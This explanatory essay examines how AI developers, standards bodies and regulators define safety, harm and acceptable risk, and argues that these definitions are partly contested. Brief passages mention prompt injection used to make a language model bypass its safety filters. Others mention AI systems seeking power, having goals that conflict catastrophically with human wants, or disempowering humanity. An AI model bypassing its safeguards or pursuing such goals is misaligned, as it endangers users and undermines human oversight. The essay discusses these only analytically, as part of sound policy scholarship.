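# Safety, harm and acceptable risk in AI: how developers and regulators define them, and whether the definitions are contested

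## What safety, harm and acceptable risk mean

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. AI companies publish safety rules for their systems, legislators write safety duties into law, and governments have set up institutes to study the dangers. These groups do not all mean the same thing by "safe". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) found no clear consensus, in practice or in academia, on what a safe AI system is.

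Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice. Part of it is about what people should protect and how much danger they should accept, which testing a model can't settle. The two are easy to confuse because anyone who calls a system safe is making both kinds of claim. Engineers developed a vocabulary for separating them long before chatbots existed.

### The basic terms

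Harm is damage to something people consider worth protecting, such as life, health, property, rights or institutions. With a household stepladder, for example, it might be a broken wrist or a smashed lamp. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that draft technical standards, usually known as Guide 51, defines harm more narrowly as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

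A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the height of a ladder's top step. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The probability depends on how often someone climbs the ladder, how likely they are to slip, and whether they can grab something if they do. A ladder in a locked cupboard poses almost no risk, even though its height is unchanged.

If the manufacturer adds rubber feet and a handrail, the risk that remains is the residual risk. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society, organisation or person is willing to bear. A family, for example, may accept a ladder that a nursery school would not. A risk threshold is a level of risk above which someone must act. To use an invented figure, the manufacturer might redesign any model that it expects to cause more than one serious fall a year per ten thousand ladders. Tolerance is an attitude that people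 put into practice by setting a threshold, and they can set the threshold in the wrong place.

Specialists use "risk" in several senses. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several technical uses, including an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value. If risk means expectation value, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person equals a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand, since both come to 0.001 expected deaths. ISO/IEC's word "combination" does not require multiplying probability by severity in this way, and a person who dreads large disasters will reject it.

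Boholm, Möller and Hansson found that non-quantitative meanings of risk dominate everyday language, and that people often use "safe", "secure" and "risky" as comparatives, according to their abstract, reprinted in barfblog's *The trouble with meanings of risk, safety and security* (2015). Calling one thing safer than another requires only a scale, but calling it safe also requires someone to choose a cut-off point on that scale.

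### The judgement inside the definition

The dominant definition of safety in engineering is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. ISO/IEC (1990) used almost exactly those words in an early edition of Guide 51. Fearnley and Habli cite William Lowrance among the sources of the idea. In *Of acceptable risk* (1976), Lowrance gave "Measuring risk" and "Judging safety" separate chapters. Harold Davis drew out this distinction the same year in *Public safety*, a Physics Today editorial. He wrote that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, and that the public or its representatives must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and therefore whether the thing is safe.

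The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms and define tolerable risk as the level accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society". Anyone applying the definition of safety must therefore first find out, or assume, what a society accepts.

In ISO/IEC's procedure, judgement comes in when someone sets the tolerable level of risk. The earlier steps are mainly investigation. The assessor identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then each hazard, and estimates the risk. In the next step, which the guide calls risk evaluation, the assessor compares the estimate with the tolerable level and, if the risk is too high, reduces it and repeats the process. The estimate doesn't determine that level. ISO/IEC suggest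 basing it on society's values, a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as cost effectiveness, but they give no formula for weighing these. They also want the level reviewed as technology and knowledge improve, so an unchanged stepladder can stop being safe when a cheap, better latch comes on the market.

Other industries also define safety in terms of acceptable risk. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, quotes the international aviation definition of safety as a state in which risks are reduced and controlled "to an acceptable level". The IEC vocabulary for electrical energy storage notes that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". ISO/IEC advise against using the word "safety" where it adds no information, because the public tends to understand "safe" as protected from every hazard. For example, they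 prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

If safety depends only on whether people accept the risk, a dangerous product can count as safe. Tutorialspoint's *Engineering Ethics*, a set of course notes, describes a shopper who buys an unbranded electric dryer, underestimates the danger and ends up in hospital with a shock or a burn. By that definition, the dryer was safe when he bought it, because he had accepted the risk. Requiring the judgement to rest on a sound estimate of the risk would fix this, and most people who use the definition probably assume that already.

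Benefits are harder to deal with. Someone trapped by fire on the third floor may reasonably accept the risk of jumping, but nobody would call the jump safe. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, nevertheless argued that people should consider a technology's risks together with its benefits, and should not decide whether those risks are acceptable without the views of everyone who may be exposed. ISO/IEC's mention of cost effectiveness suggests a similar view of benefits. The drawback is that engineers will sometimes call something "safe" when they mean that it is worth the danger. This could be a serious problem with AI, because a developer who weighs a model's benefits also stands to earn from them.

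### Three questions in one sentence

Someone who calls an AI system safe is judging which harms count, how much risk of those harms is acceptable, and whether the system stays within that level.

An answer is technically fixed if evidence and accepted methods determine it, so that competent people must reach the same answer even if they want different things. It is politically contested if people who agree on all the evidence still disagree because they value different things or would bear different shares of the harm. Two similar-looking cases are answers that are unknown, where more evidence would help, and answers that an authority has settled. A law, for example, can end the argument about stepladders for practical purposes without any new evidence.

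Technical facts about a system cannot by themselves determine which harms count as *safety* harms. Tests can show that a chatbot makes some users anxious, or that a hiring program marks down applicants with certain surnames, but they cannot show whether anxiety or unfair hiring belongs on the list. Careful authors draw up different lists. ISO/IEC name people, property and the environment, while *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) names individuals, environments and institutions. The choice is politically contested when both sides know what the system does and still want different lists.

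Measurement alone usually cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. It comes close when a substance has no effect below a certain dose and staying below that dose costs nothing. More often, risk falls gradually as spending on safety rises, with no natural stopping point. Two people can then accept the same estimate of fatal falls per million ladders but disagree about whether the ladder should be sold. Some regulators state the acceptable level as a number, which makes it public and easier to enforce, but the number is still a choice about how much risk to accept.

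Once somebody has set the list of harms and the acceptable level of risk, whether a system stays within that level is a factual question. The answer is technically fixed if a test, a record of use or a proof gives a yes or no that any competent checker could reproduce. A load test on a stepladder comes close to this. Fearnley and Habli stress that safety depends on the operational context, so a result for one use may not hold for another, and for an AI model with thousands of uses the answer will often be "unknown". Politics can enter here too, because two checkers with the same incomplete data may reach different verdicts if one is more afraid of passing a dangerous system and the other of blocking a useful one.

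### Disputes over a word, a level and the facts

Two people arguing about whether a chatbot for teenagers is safe may disagree about the facts. One may think that it encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million, and the other in one in a thousand. Chat logs could help settle this. They may also agree on the rate but disagree about whether that level of risk is acceptable. Or one may call the chatbot's swearing a safety problem while the other calls it bad manners. If they would treat the swearing the same way once they had a separate word for each meaning of "safety", they disagreed only about the word. If they would still act differently, they disagree about which harms people should be protected from, and clearer definitions will not settle that.

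Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, saw this confusion in international relations, where writers were "redefining" security to include the environment, the economy or human rights. He thought most of them were more concerned with changing governments' priorities than with the concept itself. Their proposals rested on normative arguments about whose values to protect and empirical arguments about the size of the threats. Baldwin wrote that presenting such arguments as conceptual exaggerates the conceptual differences between the parties and makes it harder for scholars to communicate. New definitions of AI safety are worth checking for the same confusion.

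### Essentially contested concepts

Some arguments over a word seem to go on forever even though no one is confused. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) tried to explain what distinguishes these arguments. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera agree on what "painted in oils" means, so examining the paint can settle the question. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may have no such agreement, because they are disputing how "work of art" should be used.

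Gallie's model case is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. It has no points, judges or end of season, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to win others over to the team and its idea of good bowling. All the supporters give some weight to the same qualities, since nobody can bowl with speed alone, but they rank those qualities differently.

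He set out five defining conditions. The concept must commend some achievement. That achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank the parts differently without absurdity. The concept must be open, meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as the achievement in ways nobody can predict. Each party must know that others contest its use of the concept, and must have some grasp of the criteria those others apply. Democracy was one of his real examples. Some people take it to mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, others that all citizens have an equal chance of political leadership, and others that citizens take a continuous part in political life.

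Gallie added two conditions to distinguish essential contestedness from confusion, because a critic could object that such people are using one word for several things and need only notice it. First, all the parties must trace their use of the word to a common exemplar whose authority they accept, as many political movements trace theirs to the French Revolution. Second, it must be plausible that their competition sustains or improves the exemplar's original achievement.

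A concept can be vague without being contested. "Tall" has no sharp boundary, but people don't form rival camps over its meaning. Gallie granted that essentially contested concepts are persistently vague, but they differ from merely vague ones because people use them against one another. Accepted methods eventually settle disputes between scientific hypotheses with what he called a "knock-out". Argument does not resolve disputes over essentially contested concepts, though he insisted that the parties can have perfectly respectable arguments and evidence.

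Baldwin doubted that security meets these conditions. Some theorists of international relations treat it as a prize that all states compete for, but he pointed to Arnold Wolfers, who observed in 1952 that states vary widely in how much they value it. If so, saying that one state has more security than another is no more a compliment than saying it has more land. Baldwin also separated a strong version of the thesis, in which there are no grounds for preferring any conception to another, from a weaker one, in which some conceptions are better than others but none is the best, so a definition can still be improved.

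Safety fits Gallie's account better in some respects. Calling a machine safe normally commends it, people can rank the harms differently, and new technology keeps changing what is achievable. It is doubtful, though, that safety has the common exemplar Gallie's account requires. Fearnley and Habli cite several researchers who treat AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, which would supply one. Lin and colleagues, however, describe an "AI safety" that took shape from the mid-2000s around hypothetical superintelligent machines. If these are separate traditions under one name, some of the disagreement is confusion that separate names would resolve. In any case, only the choice of harms and the choice of acceptable level could be essentially contested. Whether a given system stays within a given level is much more like what Gallie calls a scientific hypothesis.

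### Safety and security

English speakers usually use "safety" when the threat is an accident and "security" when it is an adversary. Lin and colleagues explain the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to check for errors. This doesn't stop Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared with Bob. Noise and Eve may do identical damage to the message, but only Eve adapts to the defence, so Bob can learn little about the risk she poses from a failure rate measured under ordinary noise.

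Under one pair of definitions, AI safety means avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security means resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical system can protect its data well but still harm patients through biased advice.

In AI, safety and security often overlap. A hacked car that crashes is a failure of both. In a prompt injection, an attacker uses crafted text to make a language model bypass its safety filters. The attack is deliberate, but it works better on a model that has poor input checks or is overly trusting, which Lin and colleagues class as safety flaws. Plain misuse is harder to classify. If a model helps a criminal with a fraud, nobody has attacked the system, but the criminal intends the harm. The *International AI Safety Report*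 of 2025 puts malicious use under safety, while Lin and colleagues prefer to keep the two terms separate so that each kind of threat gets suitable defences. Both conventions are workable, and the dispute so far is about terminology.

It can become a dispute over harms. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute. According to Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a post by an American advocacy group, the institute would now concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with bias and freedom of speech explicitly out of scope. The group did not much mind the name. It objected that a body concerned only with misuse would neglect systems that fail on their own, in a power grid or a financial market, for instance. (Scholars of international relations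 also study "security" in a wider sense, as a status that political actors confer on an issue.)

Not every language distinguishes safety from security. The same post notes that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both, including in discussions of AI. Someone translating a Chinese official's remarks on AI *ānquán* therefore has to choose between "safety", which suggests accidents, and "security", which suggests adversaries. The French title of Guide 51 uses *sécurité* where the English has "safety", although the guide is about accidents and foreseeable misuse rather than adversaries.

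## Which harms count as safety harms

AI systems can cause many kinds of harm, from insulting a lonely user to helping a criminal make a poison. This leaves more room to disagree about which harms count as safety problems than there is with a stepladder, where the main risk is falls. The answer affects who gets research money and whom governments ask for advice.

### The engineering list

Safety science, the study of accidents in engineered systems, counts only the harms listed in ISO/IEC's guide, which are harms to health, property and the environment. According to Fearnley and Habli, "health" has mostly meant bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Fatigue and mental overload count too, since a pilot overloaded by a cluttered cockpit display may react too late. Safety engineers have treated injustice as secondary, if they have considered it at all.

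Fearnley and Habli link the short list of harms to the machines that engineers had to assess. A nuclear power station follows fixed procedures, has clear boundaries and fails in ways that its designers largely understand. It can kill people, but it can't cause harms such as the refusal of a loan. Industry standards for electronic safety systems and for road vehicles still use this idea of safety, so a company that puts AI into a car starts from the same short list.

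### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. Bullying was one of his examples. In the 1970s psychologists used the word for deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word later came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online, which Haslam called horizontal creep. It also came to cover milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight, which he called vertical creep.

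Fearnley and Habli argue that, since people began applying the word "safety" to AI, it has expanded to cover both new kinds of harm and less severe ones. They give injustice as an example of a new kind. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to assess. The UK's AI Safety Institute included biased outputs and influence on democracy, though it later dropped bias when it removed "safety" from its name. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted a definition wide enough to include poor labour practices in the AI supply chain.

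Their other horizontal example is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. As examples of vertical creep, they cite researchers who want standard safety tests of chatbots to cover users' "emotional wellbeing" or offensive language. These researchers are partly motivated by concern for vulnerable people. A remark that most users would shrug off may do real damage to someone who is already depressed and talks to the chatbot every night.

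These examples show that some influential people now use "safety" broadly, but not how many do or how quickly usage changed. The claim about extinction is the least convincing, because killing everyone is plainly a harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the ability to create a worthwhile future, which does go beyond the engineering list. The starting point is also a problem. Lin and colleagues say that one tradition of AI safety formed around superintelligent machines in the mid-2000s. If so, extinction was the original safety harm for its members, and rudeness from chatbots was added later.

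Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the creep is good or bad overall, but they think a longer list helps assessors notice harms they would otherwise miss and see how different harms interact. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Once "safe" can mean many things, the writer of a safety case has to state which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This only helps if writers are specific, and a company could just as easily use the wider meaning of "safe" to stay vague.

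The main problem Fearnley and Habli describe is conflict within the field. They quote John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complaining that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking America's workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and save the jobs of laid-off workers. A vague concept of safety also makes it easier for a developer to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice Fearnley and Habli warn about as "safetywashing".

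### The argument for covering every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition of AI safety that is close to the widest possible. Their "Safety Conception" counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Many researchers would agree if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think these researchers often act as if they held a narrower view. Wikipedia's article on AI safety had the same inconsistency. It defined the field in terms of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field was "particularly concerned with existential risks".

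Their argument starts from the premise that a field's boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with, what funders support and which experts politicians hear from. If so, people can reasonably choose a definition for its usefulness, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the definition to explain why the field's central projects belong together, and to help reduce the harm that AI causes.

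The next premise is that harm prevention unites the central projects of AI safety. Philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power has little else in common with software that flags unusual inputs. Limiting the field to future catastrophes would exclude much of its everyday technical work, which consists of experiments on existing models and is useful against many sorts of harm, while limiting it to the methods of safety engineering would exclude the philosophy. Either limit would also hide the causes that different harms share. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text.

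To support the premise about reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the first, funders and politicians choose projects and experts purely by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI. In the second, they consider only future catastrophes, and in the third, only work that uses engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first will probably prevent more harm, because the other two will pass over some projects that would have prevented it. They therefore recommend, for example, that research on social harms and on catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, and that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

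The unrestricted community does well in this comparison largely because its members are assumed to judge every project on its merits. A real field with a broad name might instead favour work that is fashionable or easy to measure, and a narrow field of people who know one problem thoroughly could then prevent more harm. Determining which kind of field prevents more harm would require comparing actual research communities.

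### Objections to the wide definition

Some people fear that work on catastrophes would lose out if it had to compete with everything else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. They think it should come first only if it prevents more harm than other work, and they suspect that it doesn't. Their reply assumes that funders can compare an unfair loan refusal with a small chance of extinction on a single scale. Funders may not agree on a scale even when they agree on the probabilities. A city avoids a similar problem by giving its fire brigade its own budget, so nobody has to weigh fires against potholes every month.

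Another objection is that the methods are too different. An audit of a hiring program may need employment law and labour statistics, while a proof that a robot arm stays within set limits needs mathematics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a common complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" give them little guidance on how to build or train a model. Fearnley and Habli add that separate fields make it easier to assign responsibility and to fit methods to problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by its aim, so their definition allows for a mixture of methods. Medicine, similarly, includes both surgeons and epidemiologists. But putting all the harms in one field doesn't mean that one test or score could cover them.

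The objection that "safety" would come to cover every value is harder to answer, because advocates can redescribe almost any loss as a harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that plenty of ethical work on AI would remain outside the field, including work on who may legitimately hold power, transparency valued for its own sake, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and the use of AI to help people flourish. But they also list "private concentration of power and resources" among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety.

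Proponents of the Safety Conception acknowledge that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. Work that challenges those assumptions often falls outside their definition. The definition therefore describes how to organise a field once people know what the harms are. Two people who accept it can still disagree about safety because they disagree about what counts as a harm, such as whether a crude joke does.

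### Reserving the word for catastrophe

Many people in the field use "AI safety" mainly for catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of such work, which thinks an AI system whose objectives do not fully capture what people want will probably have incentives that conflict catastrophically with those wants. They also quote the researcher Richard Ngo, who worries that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced AI threatens human survival or leads to permanent disempowerment.

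It makes sense to treat these risks separately because nobody can undo an extinction. The owner of a biased hiring program can fix it after an audit, although that comes too late for the applicants it has rejected. Engineers normally improve safety by studying accidents, but here they would have to take precautions before the first one, on evidence that many people will find weak. If this work were combined with ordinary product safety, it could permanently get lower priority than harms that already have victims and statistics.

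This justifies separate attention, and perhaps separate funding, but it doesn't entitle one group to the general term. Some researchers say "AGI safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means systems with broadly human-level abilities or better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to a separate discipline under any label. They think catastrophic risks are often larger versions of familiar ones, such as the undermining of elections, and that researchers who know the familiar version can contribute.

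Critics of the focus on catastrophic risks often call it a distraction. In Roytburg and Miller's account of the argument, focusing on unlikely but enormous future risks takes money, talent and attention away from harms that AI is already causing, mostly to marginalised groups. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, which Roytburg and Miller leave open. Concern about extinction could draw funds away from research on bias, or it could bring new money and political interest to AI's harms in general.

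### "Safety for whom?"

Other critics ask whose safety people have in mind. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in the Science article *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), which Fearnley and Habli quote, that companies and others use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They concluded that making advanced AI safe means reducing the risks to those values too. Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 statement of principles.

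Kamala Harris, then US vice president, similarly asked on her visit to Britain for the 2023 summit whether explicit deepfake photographs were not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner was threatening her with them. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes her to be asking "safety for whom?" People who worry about extinction can answer "everyone". Wang worries that talking about humanity in general can make it easy to overlook the people a system harms while working as intended. Automated social services, for instance, may benefit an average citizen while worsening discrimination against poor applicants.

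The same issue arises beyond the usual critics of AI. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety, and called the concept of safety in AI "disputed and evolving". It counted the working conditions of people who label training data, and the environmental effects of mines and data centres, as part of safety. A camera system may protect workers on a dangerous site only because badly paid people elsewhere labelled the images it learned from. Data centres that make one workplace more productive may leave a town near them short of drinking water.

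These are strong arguments against measuring safety only by a total or an average, because the total can be low even when a minority is badly harmed. They settle less about which harms belong on the list. The engineering list already included unsafe working conditions and polluted water, and Coldicutt and colleagues mostly change how far along the supply chain the assessor has to look.

Some critics do not want their concerns to count as "safety". In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), then policy director of the research institute Data & Society, drew on Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's administration tried to protect Black Americans from mob attacks by declaring a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made "lawful" violence more legitimate, and reformers ended up modernising police procedures. Chen fears that people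 who object to mass surveillance and the decline of workers' power will likewise end up with audits and reporting requirements. This historical analogy can't establish that AI policy will go the same way, but it gives a reason to question the assumption that calling a harm a safety issue helps to address it.

### AI safety as a boundary object

People who mean different things by "AI safety" still sign the same declarations and sit on the same committees. Wang explains this by calling AI safety a boundary object, a concept that different communities can share without agreeing on a precise definition. They have a loose common understanding of it, and each community interprets it to suit its own work.

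The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights aimed to keep ordinary use of a system within acceptable risk, and it counted discrimination as a harm. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, mainly addressed models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered both sets of concerns, along with jobs and biological weapons, under the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

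Unlike the rivals in Gallie's account, groups that share a boundary object can cooperate without ever arguing over the word's proper use. Wang sees a danger in this. He says American limits on selling advanced chips to China are mostly about competition, but they can also pass as a safety measure because they restrict who can build powerful models. Rivalry with China might make a catastrophe more likely, and the shared word hides that trade-off.

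A declaration can rely on a loose understanding of which harms count, but before a particular model can be tested, someone has to choose a list of harms to look for, which might include biased loan decisions, help with biological weapons or both.

### How divided the researchers are

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies the people who worry most about catastrophe as a community with its own ways of producing knowledge. It traces how effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety came together in that community, and how the ideas spread through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside universities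 and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately focused on this one community, so their study is good evidence that it exists but doesn't show how much of AI safety research it accounts for.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed published research instead. They searched two large academic databases up to 1 November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. After screening nearly 2,800 results, they kept 383 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as images too corrupted for a classifier to recognise. Many others covered monitoring, badly specified systems or attacks on models. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that addressed existential risk directly.

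"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that AI safety research is much broader than its public image, and argues for a pluralistic conception of the field. It argues that presenting AI safety as a response to existential risk excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt predictions of existential risk resist safety measures in general.

The search methods favoured this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh admit that the databases leave out the online forums and most of the preprints where researchers concerned with existential risk often publish. They also searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and a search for "robust" will find papers about noise. They partly offset this by excluding papers that gave no safety motive. Their result is compatible with that of Ahmed and colleagues, since a close-knit community can dominate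 the public discussion while producing a small share of the journal articles.

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research by examining who writes papers together. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified each paper by its vocabulary, and about 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms and 9.5% used both. Among authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, far more than in randomly shuffled networks. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7%.

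So safety and ethics researchers are divided, at least at these conferences, but the headline figure may make the division look starker than it is. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of the researchers in that network as having used both vocabularies, so many have worked on topics from both sides. Specialists also tend to write with others in their field. The comparison with random networks rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether safety and ethics are further apart than, say, computer vision and translation. Co-authorship also can't show that researchers are apart because they disagree about harm, since they may have trained in different departments.

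### Raters who disagree about the same image

People who agree on a category of harm may still disagree about whether a particular output belongs in it. This matters because developers often pay people to rate a model's outputs as safe or unsafe, then reduce the ratings to a single verdict. The DICES dataset, by Aroyo and colleagues, recorded how a diverse set of raters judged the safety of conversational AI. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DICES, extended the approach to generated images in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), with a dataset called DIVE.

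They took 1,000 images and their prompts from a public collection of over 6,000 that contestants had submitted as unsafe. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image, and the team favoured those on which the raters disagreed. They then recruited people from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, and kept 637 people after quality checks. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

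Raters agreed little overall, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Differences between groups were statistically significant but mostly small. The probability that a woman rated harm to herself higher than a man rated harm to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The equivalent probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gender and ethnicity gaps were smaller when people rated harm to others.

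Rastogi and colleagues' figures show a weaker link between demographics and differences in viewpoint than their term "crucial proxy" implies. Even young Black raters, the most cohesive group, agreed with one another only about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, including those of the same age, gender and ethnicity. The team also chose images that had already divided opinion, so the low agreement is weak evidence of how often people disagree over ordinary outputs.

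Small differences in ratings can still change which images pass. The team simulated a typical safety evaluation by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everybody else, then averaging each set. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each tended to flag between 24 and 28 that the comparison panels would have passed. A company that recruited its raters from one group would therefore release a slightly different set of images and might not notice the difference.

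The trained policy raters marked 24% of the images unsafe. They and two automated filters missed many cases of bias, judged by the diverse raters' most common score, though the policy raters did better on violent and sexual images. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the gap. They call the missed cases "false negatives", which treats the diverse raters as correct. A company that treated its written policy as correct would call the same cases false alarms by the diverse raters. Collecting more ratings would not settle which description is right, because the disagreement is about whose judgment should decide whether an image is unsafe.

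## How engineers set a level of acceptable risk

Most numerical limits on risk in engineering concern deaths, because people rarely disagree about whether someone has died, whereas they can disagree about whether an image is harmful. Someone still has to decide how many deaths are too many, and in the 1960s the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr thought this could be done using statistics.

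### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Starr studied accidental deaths from technologies in public use. He argued that societies reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its death toll by trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can infer how much risk people would accept from the risks they already bear and the benefits they get in return, without having to ask them. This is called a "revealed preference" method.

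His best-known estimate was that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them, such as electricity generation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes his recommended upper limit for nuclear power, about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He considered this equivalent to the everyday risks that people normally accept.

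The method works only if people have had a fair chance to correct a bad balance. A woman may take a job at an unguarded machine because it is the only job in town, or because nobody told her about the last accident. An analyst can tell from the accident figures that she bore the risk, but not whether she thought it was reasonable.

For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable for each. The members generally thought that current risks were too high, so people can evidently live with a risk without finding it acceptable. Their ratings of existing risk also had little systematic relationship to their ratings of benefit, which fits poorly with the theory that society has already traded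 one against the other.

They cared about more than the number of deaths. People's attitudes to a risk depend heavily on how much they dread it and how uncertain or unfamiliar it seems, and they dread a risk partly because they have no choice or control over it. Almost forty years later, Americans still ranked the risks in almost the same order, and dread had become more influential. Someone who objects to a risk because she never consented to it hasn't miscounted the deaths, though an engineer might call it irrational to fear one technology more than another that kills as many people.

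Surveys have weaknesses too. Seventy-six members of one organisation can't represent a country, and respondents can call a risk too high without having to pay for its removal, which may be expensive. Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* presents surveys and recorded statistics as the two ways to find out what a society prefers. When the two methods give different results, someone has to decide whether to go by the risks people put up with or by what they say they want.

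### Risk to one person and risk to many

Individual risk is the probability that a particular person will die from a hazard in a given year. Societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), considers both. According to its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), it normally calculates individual risk for a hypothetical person who is more exposed than anyone else, such as someone who lives at the site boundary. Averaging the risk over the whole country would make it look negligible for almost any power station.

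A technology can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people at random in a nearby city of one million. Each resident's risk is only 1 in 50 million a year, far below the level British regulators consider broadly acceptable. But the chance of the accident is twice ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

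Engineers sometimes try to account for the risk of mass casualties by dividing the limit on one person's risk by the number of people exposed. This is a mistake. A person's own risk doesn't become less tolerable when more people are exposed, so the risk of mass casualties needs a separate limit.

How harm is spread across people also matters for injuries. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Starr's example of a value system that treats disabling one person for a year as worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Both outcomes total 365 days of disability, so anyone who prefers one must be relying on a view about fairness or about how suffering accumulates.

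### The British limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It rules out "unacceptable" risks whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. People put up with "tolerable" risks for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the risks are properly controlled. "Broadly acceptable" risks are those that people regard as trivial in daily life.

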